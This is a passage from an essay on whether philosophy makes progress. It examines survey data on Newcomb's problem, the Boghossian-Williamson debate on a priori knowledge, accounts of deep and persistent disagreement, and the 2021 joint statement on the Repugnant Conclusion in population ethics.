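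These cases have made both positions harder to hold in their original forms, but they have not produced a premise that one side must accept and the other can use against it. This looks much like what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement, although the arguments include an unusual amount of mathematics that both sides accept.

### What philosophers choose

*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* reports that 31% of philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers survey favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The other 47% gave some other response, such as not knowing the problem. In 2020, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. These percentages are higher mainly because they leave out 714 people who skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. On a comparable basis, the balance barely changed in eleven years of argument,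 with support going from 31.4% to 31.2% for two boxes and from 21.3% to 20.1% for one.

Specialists agree more. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. An online post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks down the answers from leading departments by field:

| Field | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 470 | 28% | 43% |
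| Decision theory | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% |

Two-boxers might say that decision theorists have thought hardest about the problem and mostly reached the right answer. The post's author, a one-boxer, considers decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and says that every other field did much better at "getting more utility in Newcomb's problem". A two-boxer would reject that measure of success, so the two would also disagree about what this table shows.

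We cannot tell from the figures whether studying decision theory persuades people to take both boxes or whether two-boxers are more likely to take up the subject. Of 217 philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey, 18% chose one box and 16% chose two, which suggests that opinion shifts between undergraduate study and the profession. The cause could be good arguments, teachers passing on their own view, or differences in who stays in philosophy. Several of the groups are also very small. If three of the 17 specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy had switched from one box to two, their majority would have reversed.

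### Whether the two sides answer different questions

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the question of what kind of person it is advantageous to be with the question of what to do once the boxes are full. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an online essay, discusses the assumption that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. It quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a rational person never ends up "envying someone else's mere choices". In his example, Rachel takes both boxes and envies Irene only for her choice to take one.

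A causal theorist can reply that Rachel should envy Irene's disposition, since that is what the predictor detected. If someone had offered Rachel a pill before the prediction that would turn her into a one-boxer, a causal theorist would have told her to take it, because it would have caused the predictor to leave a million. An evidential theorist would have agreed. The two sides therefore give the same advice before the prediction and disagree only about what to do after it.

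Even that remaining disagreement could be partly about words. Lewis distinguished V-rationality, which means maximising expected value on the evidential calculation, from U-rationality, which means maximising it on the causal one. Everyone agrees that taking one box is V-rational and that taking both is U-rational. If philosophers used only these two terms instead of "rational", they would no longer seem to contradict each other.

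Ordinary usage does not settle which of the two "rational" means. In everyday life, a choice that is evidence of a good result is usually also a cause of it, so people rarely need to separate them. Nozick later observed that people's answers depend on the amounts. Many two-boxers would leave the transparent box behind if it held only $1, although causal reasoning still favours taking it. If it held $900,000, many one-boxers would take both, although with a 99% accurate predictor taking one box still yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields only $910,000. Many people therefore seem to be drawn to both ways of reasoning, much as Knobe found with free will.

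But new words would not settle what the player should do. She can know that one choice is V-rational and the other U-rational and still wonder whether to leave the $1,000. Lewis and Ahmed would give her opposite advice, and she could not follow both.

The dispute also continues when both sides agree on what they mean by "if". *Two-boxing is irrational* challenges Gibbard and Harper, who deny that if the player were to take only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it. English speakers often accept conditionals in which a later event implies an earlier one. For example, they will say of a man obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate a different meaning for such conditionals, but still rejects their conclusion that taking both boxes is rational.

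The case for a real dispute is therefore stronger. Separating dispositions from acts removes part of the disagreement, but the rest is about whether the standard for rational choice should be what an option would bring about or what it is evidence of. Two philosophers who want different things from a theory of free will can each pursue their own question, but a player in Newcomb's problem has to choose between taking one box and taking both, so she needs a reason to prefer one standard. The reasons offered are that one-boxers get rich and that two-boxers always get $1,000 more than they would have by taking one box. Each side has already accepted the other's fact without changing its mind.

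## Boghossian and Williamson on a priori knowledge

One-boxers and two-boxers accept the same facts and disagree about what makes a choice rational. Paul Boghossian, of New York University, and Timothy Williamson, of Oxford, have had a similar disagreement for about twenty years over what entitles people to believe things they work out just by thinking. *Debating the A Priori* (2020) collects the exchange in alternating chapters, so readers can see how each man answered the other and what he changed.

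The exchange is a good but slightly unfair test of the third step in the case for pessimism, which says that philosophers under pressure go from arguing about the question to arguing about the method for answering it, and then about what philosophy is. Thinking is philosophers' main method, so a dispute about what thinking can justify is close to a dispute about method from the start. Even if Boghossian and Williamson end up arguing about method, philosophers who disagree about free will might not.

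### What it means to know something a priori

Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, introduces the traditional distinction between a priori and a posteriori justification with an example. A person has to look outside to find out whether it is sunny, but she does not have to look to know that if it is sunny, then it is sunny. A belief's justification is a posteriori if it depends on experience and a priori if it does not. Experience may still play what philosophers call an enabling role in a priori justification, since someone who had never come across the sun might be unable to think about sunshine at all. Defenders of the a priori deny only that experience is part of her evidence that if it is sunny, then it is sunny.

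Boghossian and Williamson both accept that people sort examples into a priori and not a priori in much the same way without conferring. People count "all squares have four sides" as a priori, for instance, but not "all wooden tables are squares". Boghossian thinks the distinction matters greatly, though he admits nobody has yet found a principle that draws it correctly or fully explained how people know anything a priori. In *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?*, Williamson argues that the distinction is real but superficial.

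They also disagree about justification in general. Boghossian, an internalist, thinks that what justifies a belief must be consciously available to the person who holds it. Williamson, an externalist, thinks that justification also depends on facts the person may not be aware of, such as whether she really sees what she seems to see.

### The right to use "and"

Suppose Mary ate the apple and the pear. Anyone can conclude that she ate the apple, but it is hard to say what justifies the inference. An argument for such a basic rule of inference would have to use logic, perhaps including the same rule, so it seems the justification must come from somewhere else.

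It can't be enough for the rule to be valid, because someone might happen to use a valid rule too obscure for anyone to rely on responsibly. People also don't have to be able to explain why the rule is good, because young children reason well without any idea of what a good reason is. In *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, a long review of the book, Wright (2023) says he knows of no one who posed this problem clearly before Boghossian. Boghossian answered that part of understanding "and" is being disposed to draw this inference. Someone who draws it is only doing what her grasp of the word requires, so nobody can fault her.

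Williamson replied that people can understand a word perfectly well and reject any rule that is supposedly built into it. Many native English speakers who are philosophers have denied that whoever knows something also believes it, and nobody thinks they need lessons in the word "know". He also imagined an expert on "and", whom Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, calls Vanna. She comes to doubt the rule on theoretical grounds, perhaps because she thinks it fails in quantum mechanics, and stops using it. The argument then went roughly as follows:

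1. Boghossian answered that Vanna may still be disposed to draw the inference and merely hold herself back. Williamson granted that her refusal alone does not refute the theory.
2. Williamson added that she might gradually lose even the disposition, as people lose old habits.
3. Boghossian said that if a theory has put her off the rule, she may still find it compelling when she considers it by itself, which is all he requires. If she cannot see why anyone would find it compelling, it is doubtful that she still means by "and" what other people mean. Nobody would say that a child who saw no appeal in the inference had mastered the word.
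4. Williamson replied that Vanna is very unlike the child. She remembers drawing the inference, expects others to draw it and can explain why she thinks they are mistaken.
5. Boghossian objected that this assumes she still has the same concept, which is the question at issue.
6. Williamson's last reply, *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), compares her to a mathematics student who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake.

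The comparison with the student makes it easier to believe that such a disposition can disappear. But it doesn't show that someone could lose all sense of the rule's appeal and still understand "and", because making the mistake was never part of understanding the mathematics. Boghossian and Williamson could by now agree on everything Vanna says and does and still disagree about whether she has the concept.

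Another philosopher, Paolo Casalegno, offered a different counterexample, a woman whose disability prevents her from making any inferences, but who can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. Boghossian replied that she would hardly count as an expert on "and", and that it would be difficult to construct a similar example for a word like "if". As a fallback, he suggested that there may be several ways to master a word, in which case a claim might be a priori for one person and not for another. This would save the theory but weaken its notion of the a priori.

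Wright chaired a debate between Boghossian and Williamson in Belfast in 2003. Almost twenty years later, he argued in a review that much of their exchange was unnecessary. Both assumed that if a rule is part of what defines a concept, anyone who grasps the concept must follow the rule, or at least be disposed to. But people can understand an ethnic slur without being inclined to use it. Wright would say instead that speakers should follow the normal use of a word unless they have a reason not to, and that this is enough to make the inference blameless. He admits that being blameless falls short of having a reason to believe the conclusion. Boghossian has suggested to him that words like "and" may need a closer link between understanding and use than other words do, but Wright found no discussion of this in the book.

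### Crimson and *Who's Who*

Williamson argues against the importance of the distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge by comparing two claims. "All crimson things are red" looks like a clear case of a priori knowledge, while "All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red", about a British reference book, is clearly a posteriori.

Williamson imagines a man named Norman, who learned the words "red" and "crimson" separately, from samples. Asked for the first time whether all crimson things are red, Norman pictures something crimson, sees that it is red and says yes. He has also learned to recognise recent volumes of *Who's Who*. Asked whether all of those are red, he pictures one, sees that it is red and says yes. Williamson thinks that Norman gains knowledge in both cases and in essentially the same way. Past experience gave Norman the concepts and also trained the skill he uses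 to answer, but he does not rely on any particular memory as evidence.

In *Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori*, Boghossian (2020) objects that Norman cannot learn about every volume from one mental picture. Norman would also need reason to think that the volumes share a colour and that the one he pictures is typical. If he has such a reason, he is remembering what the books look like. Boghossian adds that people hardly ever learn about books this way, so even a successful example might only be an odd borderline case. Williamson replies that the same objection would threaten Norman's knowledge about crimson, which was supposed to be among the best examples of a priori knowledge, and that Boghossian would need to give another account of it.

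Wright mostly agrees with Boghossian but thinks crimson is a poor example. He replaces it with the claim that all squares are diamonds, which Norman can check by picturing a square and turning it.

| | All squares are diamonds | All recent volumes are red |
|---|---|---|
| What Norman pictures | A square turning through 45° | One volume |
| What he must not doubt | That the square is typical and any square could be turned like this | That the publishers use the same colour for every volume |
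| How he could remove a doubt | By thinking about it | By asking the publishers or visiting a library |

Wright then supposes that Norman holds a real volume and a real paper square. Norman would clearly need evidence that the volume was typical before drawing a conclusion about the others. But anyone who tested a pile of paper squares before drawing a conclusion about squares would look foolish. Wright sees no reason why this difference should disappear when Norman only imagines the objects.

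This is a strong reply to Williamson's example, although Wright is not neutral, since he had already criticised Williamson's argument in a paper with Giacomo Melis. The reply also assumes that people can tell which doubts they could remove by thinking. Williamson cannot easily object to this, since he accepts that people can draw the distinction, but he could still ask why it should matter to a theory of knowledge.

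Williamson apparently gave up one argument. He had asked whether "experience" includes inner experience, such as feeling pain or doing a sum in one's head, and claimed that either answer misclassifies clear cases. Boghossian replied that there is no sharp line between inner and outer experience, since memory fits neither category neatly. Boghossian says Williamson seems to accept this.

Williamson then gave a new example in which a mathematician lazily follows someone else's written proof. He argued that seeing the steps on the page is part of what justifies the mathematician's belief in the theorem. Boghossian answered that the mathematician must either trust the author, and so know the theorem from testimony, or check each step by thinking. But Boghossian's defence commits him to a view that many of his colleagues reject, that mental states rather than propositions justify beliefs.

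### Boghossian's change of mind about intuitions

Boghossian makes the largest revision in the book. He had hoped to explain a priori knowledge by understanding alone, partly because he distrusted appeals to intuition. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) describes "a substantial change of mind". He still thinks understanding explains some cases, but now thinks philosophers cannot do without intuitions. He uses "intuition" to mean an intellectual seeming, a state in which something strikes a person as true before she is even inclined to believe it.

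One of his reasons comes from Gettier's cases. It strikes readers as true that Smith lacks knowledge, and they look for an explanation afterwards. They do not reach this judgment from a definition, since the only one most of them had was justified true belief, which implies that Smith knows.

Boghossian's other reason concerns morality. Suppose somebody's concept of wrongness includes the rule that ignoring another person's pain is wrong. One can still ask whether that is the correct concept of wrongness, but it makes no sense to ask the same about a concept of quadrilaterals that gives them four sides. He concludes that people can't know which acts are wrong just by understanding the word "wrong".

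Williamson says that when he considers Gettier's case, he finds in his mind only a conscious inclination to judge that Smith does not know. Boghossian replies that an inclination to believe something is not usually a reason to believe it. He also points to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. He says that people who know about the illusion no longer feel inclined to believe that the lines differ, but the lines still look different to them. Boghossian thinks the same happens with the principle that there is a set for every condition, which still seems true to people who know that it leads to a contradiction.

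In a later paper, *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson answers that these people may still be inclined to believe what they know to be false, and simply resist the inclination. Boghossian had argued that pigeons, parrots and even insects are subject to the illusion, although they presumably have no inclination to believe anything. One study he cited was about Alex, a grey parrot who could answer questions such as "What color bigger?" about 80% of the time. Williamson points out that the researchers credited Alex with judgments. More generally, the evidence that an animal sees the illusion is that it acts as if it believed one line was longer.

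Both men were now citing the same experiments, but these did not settle their disagreement. Behaviour that shows an animal sees the illusion does not show whether it has a seeming without an inclination to believe. Williamson is right that the experiments do not support Boghossian, but they also do not rule out Boghossian's view that seemings are separate from inclinations to believe. Williamson thinks the burden is on Boghossian to show that there are any such seemings.

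Williamson's other objection is that if intuitions justify beliefs, then even a consistent Nazi, to whom murderous beliefs seem obviously true, has justification for them. Boghossian doubts that anyone could be so consistent, but he accepts that false intuitions can provide some justification for false moral beliefs. He denies that the Nazi would therefore have justification for acting on his belief. Williamson asks why justification should depend on a person's own perspective when she forms a belief but not when she acts. He admits that neither of his arguments for linking justification for belief to justification for action is conclusive.

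### What changed and what remained

Both men changed their positions. Williamson accepted that Vanna might only be suppressing a disposition, and he rebuilt his argument about experience. Boghossian had been one of the more energetic critics of appeals to intuition, but the limits of his own theory led him to defend them, which gave Williamson something new to reject. A survey that measured only whether either man had changed his mind would count this as success, but they ended up further apart. In April 2024 Williamson added another paper on whether the distinction is superficial, according to the University of Oxford's *Timothy Williamson* page.

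Boghossian thinks that Williamson's real target is internalism. He also finds a metaphilosophical issue in the exchange. He thinks Williamson wants defenders of the a priori either to explain how it works or to admit that there may be little to it, and he asks why Williamson is impatient for this, and why now.

Williamson denies that his objections depend on externalism. In closing remarks that Wright quotes, he points out that internalists can also appeal to imagination. Wright replies that Williamson relies on externalism when he explains why imagining a colour gives Norman knowledge, because the explanation depends on how reliable Norman's skills are.

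The exchange therefore supports part of the third step. A question about the word "and" led to a general dispute about what justifies a belief, and briefly to one about how long a philosopher may go without an explanation. But after reaching internalism, Boghossian and Williamson went back to particular examples, including the parrot and the Nazi. They never argued at length about what philosophy is, so the exchange gives little support to the claim that disputes go on to that question.

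### Fogelin on deep disagreement

More worryingly, neither man may be able to defend his standard of justification without using it. In 1985 Robert Fogelin gave an influential account of such disputes, which Melchior (2024) quotes at length in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*. Fogelin observed that people normally argue against a background of shared beliefs and preferences. In a deep disagreement they lack this background because their underlying principles clash, even though they may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. Fogelin therefore concluded that deep disagreements "cannot be resolved through the use of argument".

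Michael Lynch later proposed a more exact definition. On his account, a disagreement is deep if:

1. the parties share an aim, such as believing what is true;
2. they hold different principles about which methods are most reliable, and those methods can lead to incompatible beliefs;
3. they accept no further principle that would settle the matter;
4. each can defend its principle only by an epistemically circular argument, meaning one that relies on the principle it is supposed to support.

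Somebody who tests her eyesight by reading a chart and then looking up the answers has used her eyesight to check the result. Melchior notes that Scott Aikin compares deep disagreement to the ancient problem of the criterion. To pick out the good methods, people need to know which results are correct, but to know that, they seem to need a good method.

Boghossian's defence of intuitions is somewhat like this. He argues that the verdict about Smith has strong justification and that only an intellectual seeming could provide it. If asked how he knows the justification is strong, he may have to appeal to another seeming. Williamson's theory starts from knowledge, and he treats it as obvious that the Nazi would have no justification for killing. If asked how he can rely on that, he would presumably say that he knows it.

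However, Boghossian and Williamson do not fit Fogelin's description very well, because they had the conditions for arguing. They argued for eighteen chapters, understood most of each other's objections and sometimes accepted one.

### Comparing methods by their results

Two people can disagree about why a method works and still use it together. Boghossian and Williamson both describe a case, ask what is true of it and reject theories that give the wrong answer. Boghossian thinks they rely on intuitions to do this, while Williamson thinks they often just know the answer. Both can still use the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge, and surveys suggest that people in many countries would agree with it.

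This lets them test their theories of justification without first assuming either one. Boghossian uses a well-known example against reliabilism, the externalist view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. A man has a reliable power of clairvoyance that he knows nothing about, and he suddenly finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Most people would say that his belief is not justified. Williamson uses the example of the consistent Nazi in a similar way against internalism. Both arguments start from a verdict that the critic hopes his opponent will share.

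The method has limits. Boghossian is willing to say that the Nazi's belief has some justification, so a verdict Williamson regards as damaging doesn't refute him. Boghossian repeatedly dismisses reliabilism, but Williamson doesn't defend a theory based on reliability. He holds that someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, and that philosophers should explain justification by starting from such knowledge. The clairvoyant example is therefore less of a problem for him than for a reliabilist.

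Duncan Pritchard's reply to Fogelin comes closest to describing what Boghossian and Williamson do. According to Melchior, Pritchard thinks that people in a deep disagreement can use the beliefs they still share to change each other's wider views, and so indirectly change their fundamental commitments. This takes time and depends on how much they share. Boghossian and Williamson share far more with each other than they would with someone who refused to trust any judgment about a case.

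Other replies to Fogelin are less helpful here. Andrew Lugg and Richard Feldman observe that a disagreement also ends if both sides suspend judgment. Boghossian and Williamson could do this, and it might be reasonable, but it wouldn't show whether internalism is true. Jonathan Matheson argues that people can have justification for a basic principle if it meets its own standard. But internalism and externalism might each meet its own standard, which would help each man keep his view but wouldn't help anyone choose between the two.

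Melchior thinks the discussion of "deep disagreement" rests on a confusion. Fogelin introduced the phrase as a technical term, yet later philosophers test definitions of it against their intuitions, as they would with an ordinary word like "knowledge". They also confuse disagreements that are hard to resolve with disagreements about deep questions. Fogelin's examples, disagreements about abortion and affirmative action, concern deep questions, but that does not make them irresolvable. Melchior would drop the term and study particular kinds of disagreement separately.

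The term "deep disagreement" is harmless if it means only that the parties also differ on the basic principles for settling their dispute. In that sense, Boghossian and Williamson have a deep disagreement, at least about justification. But the definition leaves open whether any argument could resolve it.

### Disputes about how to understand a topic

The length of the exchange does not answer it either. Billon and Vellozzo (2022), in *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, call a dispute persistent if the parties have had time to share their evidence and examine all the arguments while the empirical evidence has stayed much the same. They ask whether the best explanation of such persistence is that the dispute is pointless, meaning that arguing cannot show who is right. They identify four ways this could happen:

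- Verbal: the parties mean different things by the same words.
- Relativist: both are right, each by a different standard.
- Empty: neither is right, perhaps because the disputed claim is meaningless.
- Inscrutable: one is right, but the other has no access to the reasons that show it.

An inscrutable dispute is close to one that is intractable in principle. Billon and Vellozzo deny that every persistent dispute is pointless in one of these ways. They argue that some are about which of several quite different ways of understanding a topic is best, and that people can settle these disputes and make theoretical progress by doing so.

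Their main example is a controversy about mathematical functions. A function assigns an output to each input, such as a height to each point along a string. Eighteenth-century mathematicians disagreed about whether a function had to follow a single formula or could be any curve. They were partly arguing about how to use the word "function", but the choice affected which problems they could solve, and mathematicians eventually adopted a much broader definition.

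The dispute about the a priori looks similar. Boghossian and Williamson agree on how to sort the standard examples, so they are probably not just using "a priori" differently. They disagree about whether sorting them this way helps to explain anything. Two biologists could agree on which animals live in the sea but disagree about whether "sea creature" is a useful category. Such a question is worth asking even if nobody can answer it by examining more animals.

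Mathematicians could judge a definition of "function" partly by what it allowed them to prove. The philosopher Jessica Wilson argues that philosophy currently lacks fixed methodological standards, and that this best explains why philosophers have so many rival frameworks for the same topic. If she is right, philosophers who disagree about how to understand a topic may also disagree about what makes one understanding better than another. Her claim is about philosophy today, so it does not imply that such standards are impossible. Boghossian and Williamson could begin to set a standard for their own dispute by saying in advance what a useful notion of the a priori should explain.

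## The joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion

In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others agreed on part of such a standard for a dispute in population ethics, the field that asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. They agreed only that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion, the field's most notorious claim, without being inadequate for that reason. They ran no experiment, and they still disagree about which theory is right.

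### A million good lives or a billion poor ones

Suppose that a number can measure how good a life is for the person who lives it, and that any life above zero is worth living. Compare two possible populations:

| | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| Z | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion | 1 |

Total utilitarians rank populations by the sum of welfare, so they think Z is better. Average utilitarians prefer A. Even if the people in A were more numerous or better off, total utilitarians would still prefer a large enough Z, because its total welfare would be higher. Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better, other things being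 equal.

Parfit found this unacceptable, and Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, observes that most philosophers seem to agree. Average utilitarians avoid the conclusion, but they must say that one person living in constant torture at −100 is a worse outcome than millions of people at −99, because the second group's average is slightly higher. Non-utilitarians face the problem too, since anyone who thinks we have some reason to make the world better needs a view about A and Z, at least when no promises or rights are at stake.

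### How mere addition leads to the conclusion

Parfit found an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that does not assume total utilitarianism, so rejecting that theory does not solve the problem. The figures below keep the proportions of a teaching handout from Pomona College (2021).

| | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 1 million at 40 | 140 million | 70 |
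| B | 2 million at 80 | 160 million | 80 |

1. A+ is not worse than A. The original million are as well off as before, and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
3. So B is better than A.
4. The same reasoning applies to B. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are about a trillion people with welfare just above 1, and this population is better than A.

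In *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, Rocché lists the four claims that the argument proves cannot all be true: adding good lives without affecting anyone else does not make things worse; a more equal population with a higher average is better than another of the same size; "better than" is transitive; and the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Average utilitarians reject the first claim. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have questioned transitivity. Arrhenius adds that the argument's third step assumes that any two populations are comparable, so someone could say that A+ is neither better nor worse than A, nor equally good.

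### What the impossibility theorems prove

Parfit hoped that somebody would discover a "Theory X" that avoided the Repugnant Conclusion and had no other unacceptable implications. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved that any ranking of populations must either imply the conclusion or violate one of two principles, which are roughly those behind the first two steps of Parfit's argument (Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, give a short statement of the theorem). Later theorems rely on weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, proves that no ranking can satisfy all five of these, given here in rough form:

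- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is the better population.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person does not outweigh very large gains to enough other people.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one of the best off does not outweigh raising enough worse-off people to the same level.
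- Weak Non-Sadism: adding a large enough number of terrible lives is worse than adding any number of good ones.
- Weak Quality Addition: adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Opponents in population ethics, such as total utilitarians and their critics, accept these theorems as fully as physicists accept Bell's, and anyone can check the proofs. They disagree about which condition to give up, and every choice has a drawback.

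Critical-level theorists, for example, say that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, such as 10. This blocks the mere addition argument. But adding 1,000 people at welfare 1 then counts as a loss of 9,000, while adding 100 people at −50 counts as a loss of only 6,000. On this theory, it is therefore better to add the 100 people who suffer, an implication that population ethicists call the Sadistic Conclusion.

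Other theorists hold that no amount of minor pleasure can equal certain superior goods. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) object that these theorists would have to favour giving one privileged person an extra minute of opera, even if everyone else's lives went from simple contentment to nothing but severe pain.

Arrhenius sees three ways to respond to the theorems: abandon one of the conditions, become a sceptic about this part of ethics, or explain why the theorems matter less than they seem to. Philosophers could always have dropped the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, and a few did. But as late as 2019, Ryberg's encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* described the field's "cardinal philosophical task" as answering its questions without accepting the conclusion. Arrhenius says in *The impossibility of a satisfactory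 population ethics* (2011) that all the earlier impossibility results share a condition that excludes the conclusion.

### What the 29 signed

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (*Utilitas*, 2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues challenged that condition. Mark Budolfson, Dean Spears, Johan Gustafsson and Stéphane Zuber led the project, according to CPLB's *Mark Budolfson leads 29-author statement on the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), a notice from a bioethics centre at Rutgers University. The other signatories included Ng, the philosophers John Broome, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, and the economist Marc Fleurbaey.

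Their own views differed widely. Torbjörn Tännsjö had argued since 2002 that people ought to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Geir Asheim and Zuber had developed a theory designed to avoid it, which orders people from worst off to best off and gives each successive person less weight. Budolfson and Spears think that no plausible theory can avoid it. Broome had questioned whether "a life worth living" means anything clear outside a specific context.

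They agreed on three claims:

1. Implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. In other words, avoiding it is not a necessary condition for a minimally adequate theory.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The signatories did not say whether the conclusion is true or even meaningful, or whether avoiding it is desirable, and they endorsed no theory or population policy. A signatory may therefore count the conclusion heavily against a theory, as long as she does not reject the theory for that reason alone.

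### Different reasons for the same claim

Zuber and colleagues set out five lines of argument. Each signatory accepted at least one, and some rejected one or more of the others.

Intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion may be unreliable. People struggle to grasp the difference between a million and a billion, and are bad at seeing how small benefits add up across many people. They may imagine themselves in each population and prefer the one where they would live better. They may also picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition it is slightly good. These explanations do not cover everyone who rejects the conclusion, since some people think it wrong to create even one extra person at the expense of others, which involves no mistake about large numbers.

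Another is that the impossibility theorems are strong arguments for the conclusion. Some signatories add that average utilitarians face the same problem once the average includes other people. Suppose that a billion people have already lived at welfare 0. Adding the million people at 100 would raise the average to about 0.1, while adding the billion at 1 would raise it to 0.5, so an average utilitarian must prefer to add the billion. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call this Repugnant Addition. It depends on the earlier people having been badly off. If they had lived at 50, the average utilitarian would add the million. But it is hard to see why the welfare of people long dead should affect which group it is better to create.

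Some signatories argue that the conclusion makes little practical difference, because nobody will ever have to choose between A and an enormous Z. Budolfson and Spears illustrate this with climate policy. Climate change will probably lower average welfare and reduce the number of future people, so total and average utilitarians may both favour cutting emissions as fast as is politically feasible. Even when the two theories agree on a policy, though, a philosopher who wants to know which one is true will still care about imaginary cases.

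One of the remaining arguments is that nobody can use the Repugnant Conclusion to choose between theories if a life worth living cannot be defined before choosing a theory. Another is that if what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, Z may be no worse than A when the two contain different people and nobody in Z could have had a life better than one barely worth living.

Nobody could accept all of this at once, since a person who thinks the theorems prove the conclusion cannot also think it is too ill-defined to evaluate. The signatories therefore reached the same claim from different premises, a possibility left out of the case for pessimism. Turning to method did not increase their disagreement either. They could not agree on how to rank populations, but they agreed on which standard a theory has to meet. Their claim is negative and fairly small, like many of the claims that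 Chalmers grants philosophers agree on, but it concerns a standard that had shaped research for decades.

Parfit moved some way towards their position. In a 2017 article, he called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because an implausible conclusion does not justify rejecting strong arguments for it. Zuber and colleagues acknowledge that he might never have accepted their three claims.

### Objections to the statement

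Some readers thought that philosophers should not publish lists of signatures. One wrote online that they agreed with every claim in the statement but found its publication "odd and inappropriate", because it added little argument and might pressure others to conform. A junior researcher with a good idea about the Repugnant Conclusion might drop it after hearing that the experts had moved on. The critic cited the philosopher Agnes Callard, who had argued in 2019 that philosophers should not petition one another.

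Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. Other defenders said the arguments were decades old and had not changed how the field worked, so a summary signed by many people might achieve more than another article repeating them.

The critics are right that 29 signatures do not make a claim about value more likely to be true than its arguments already make it. But the signatures are good evidence about whether avoiding the conclusion is a consensus premise. If prominent specialists publicly deny a premise and their colleagues still take them seriously, then not everybody has to accept it.

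For the same reason, it matters less that the signatories may not represent the field. Six of them listed the University of Oxford as an affiliation, and three worked for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, or Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Arrhenius did not sign. Zuber and colleagues do not report how many people declined, so we can't tell from the list what most population ethicists believe, only that a substantial group of them reject the requirement.

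The agreed claim rules out a common way of arguing, though it may also seem too weak to be worth signing. A critic can no longer assume that total utilitarianism fails just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and has to explain why this implication is worse than the problems other theories face. The claim is weaker than saying that the conclusion is acceptable, but a broad group probably could not have agreed on that.

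The claim about scepticism is less secure. If ethics depends on intuitions, and the theorems force people to give up one after another, people have some reason to trust the rest less. The signatories can answer that scientists discard some observations without distrusting them all. However, scientists can often use other observations to find out which ones were faulty, whereas the theorems prove only that at least one of the conditions is false.

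Critics also complained that the statement does not say what researchers should do instead. Zuber and colleagues urge researchers to consider other properties of theories and to remember that many public decisions affect the size of future populations, but they do not say which properties matter most. Signatories who agreed that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not a decisive test of a theory could still disagree about every other test.

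### Later work on the conclusion

Within three days, CPLB called the statement the most downloaded paper in *Utilitas* and quoted Simon Beard of Cambridge University, who had described it as "an epoch-defining paper". Scopus, a citation database, has since recorded 41 citations of the statement.

There is less evidence that the statement changed what researchers do. A year later, Budolfson and Spears wrote that most of the literature still assumed that a plausible theory must avoid the conclusion. In 2022, the philosopher Ruth Chang published a chapter called *How to avoid the repugnant conclusion*. Susumu Cato, who had signed the statement, and Ko Harada cited it in a 2023 article with a new result on the impossibility of avoiding both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) also cites the statement in its search for a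 theory that avoids both.

These researchers don't contradict the statement by looking for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because its signatories left open whether avoiding it is desirable. But the signatories also said that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. Some of the work that cites Zuber and colleagues has other goals, including a 2025 article by Andrew Stawasz and Daniel Bressler on why cost-benefit analysts cannot avoid population ethics. Measuring the statement's influence would require comparing how often papers from before and after 2021 reject a theory solely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

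## Adversarial collaborations run by philosophers

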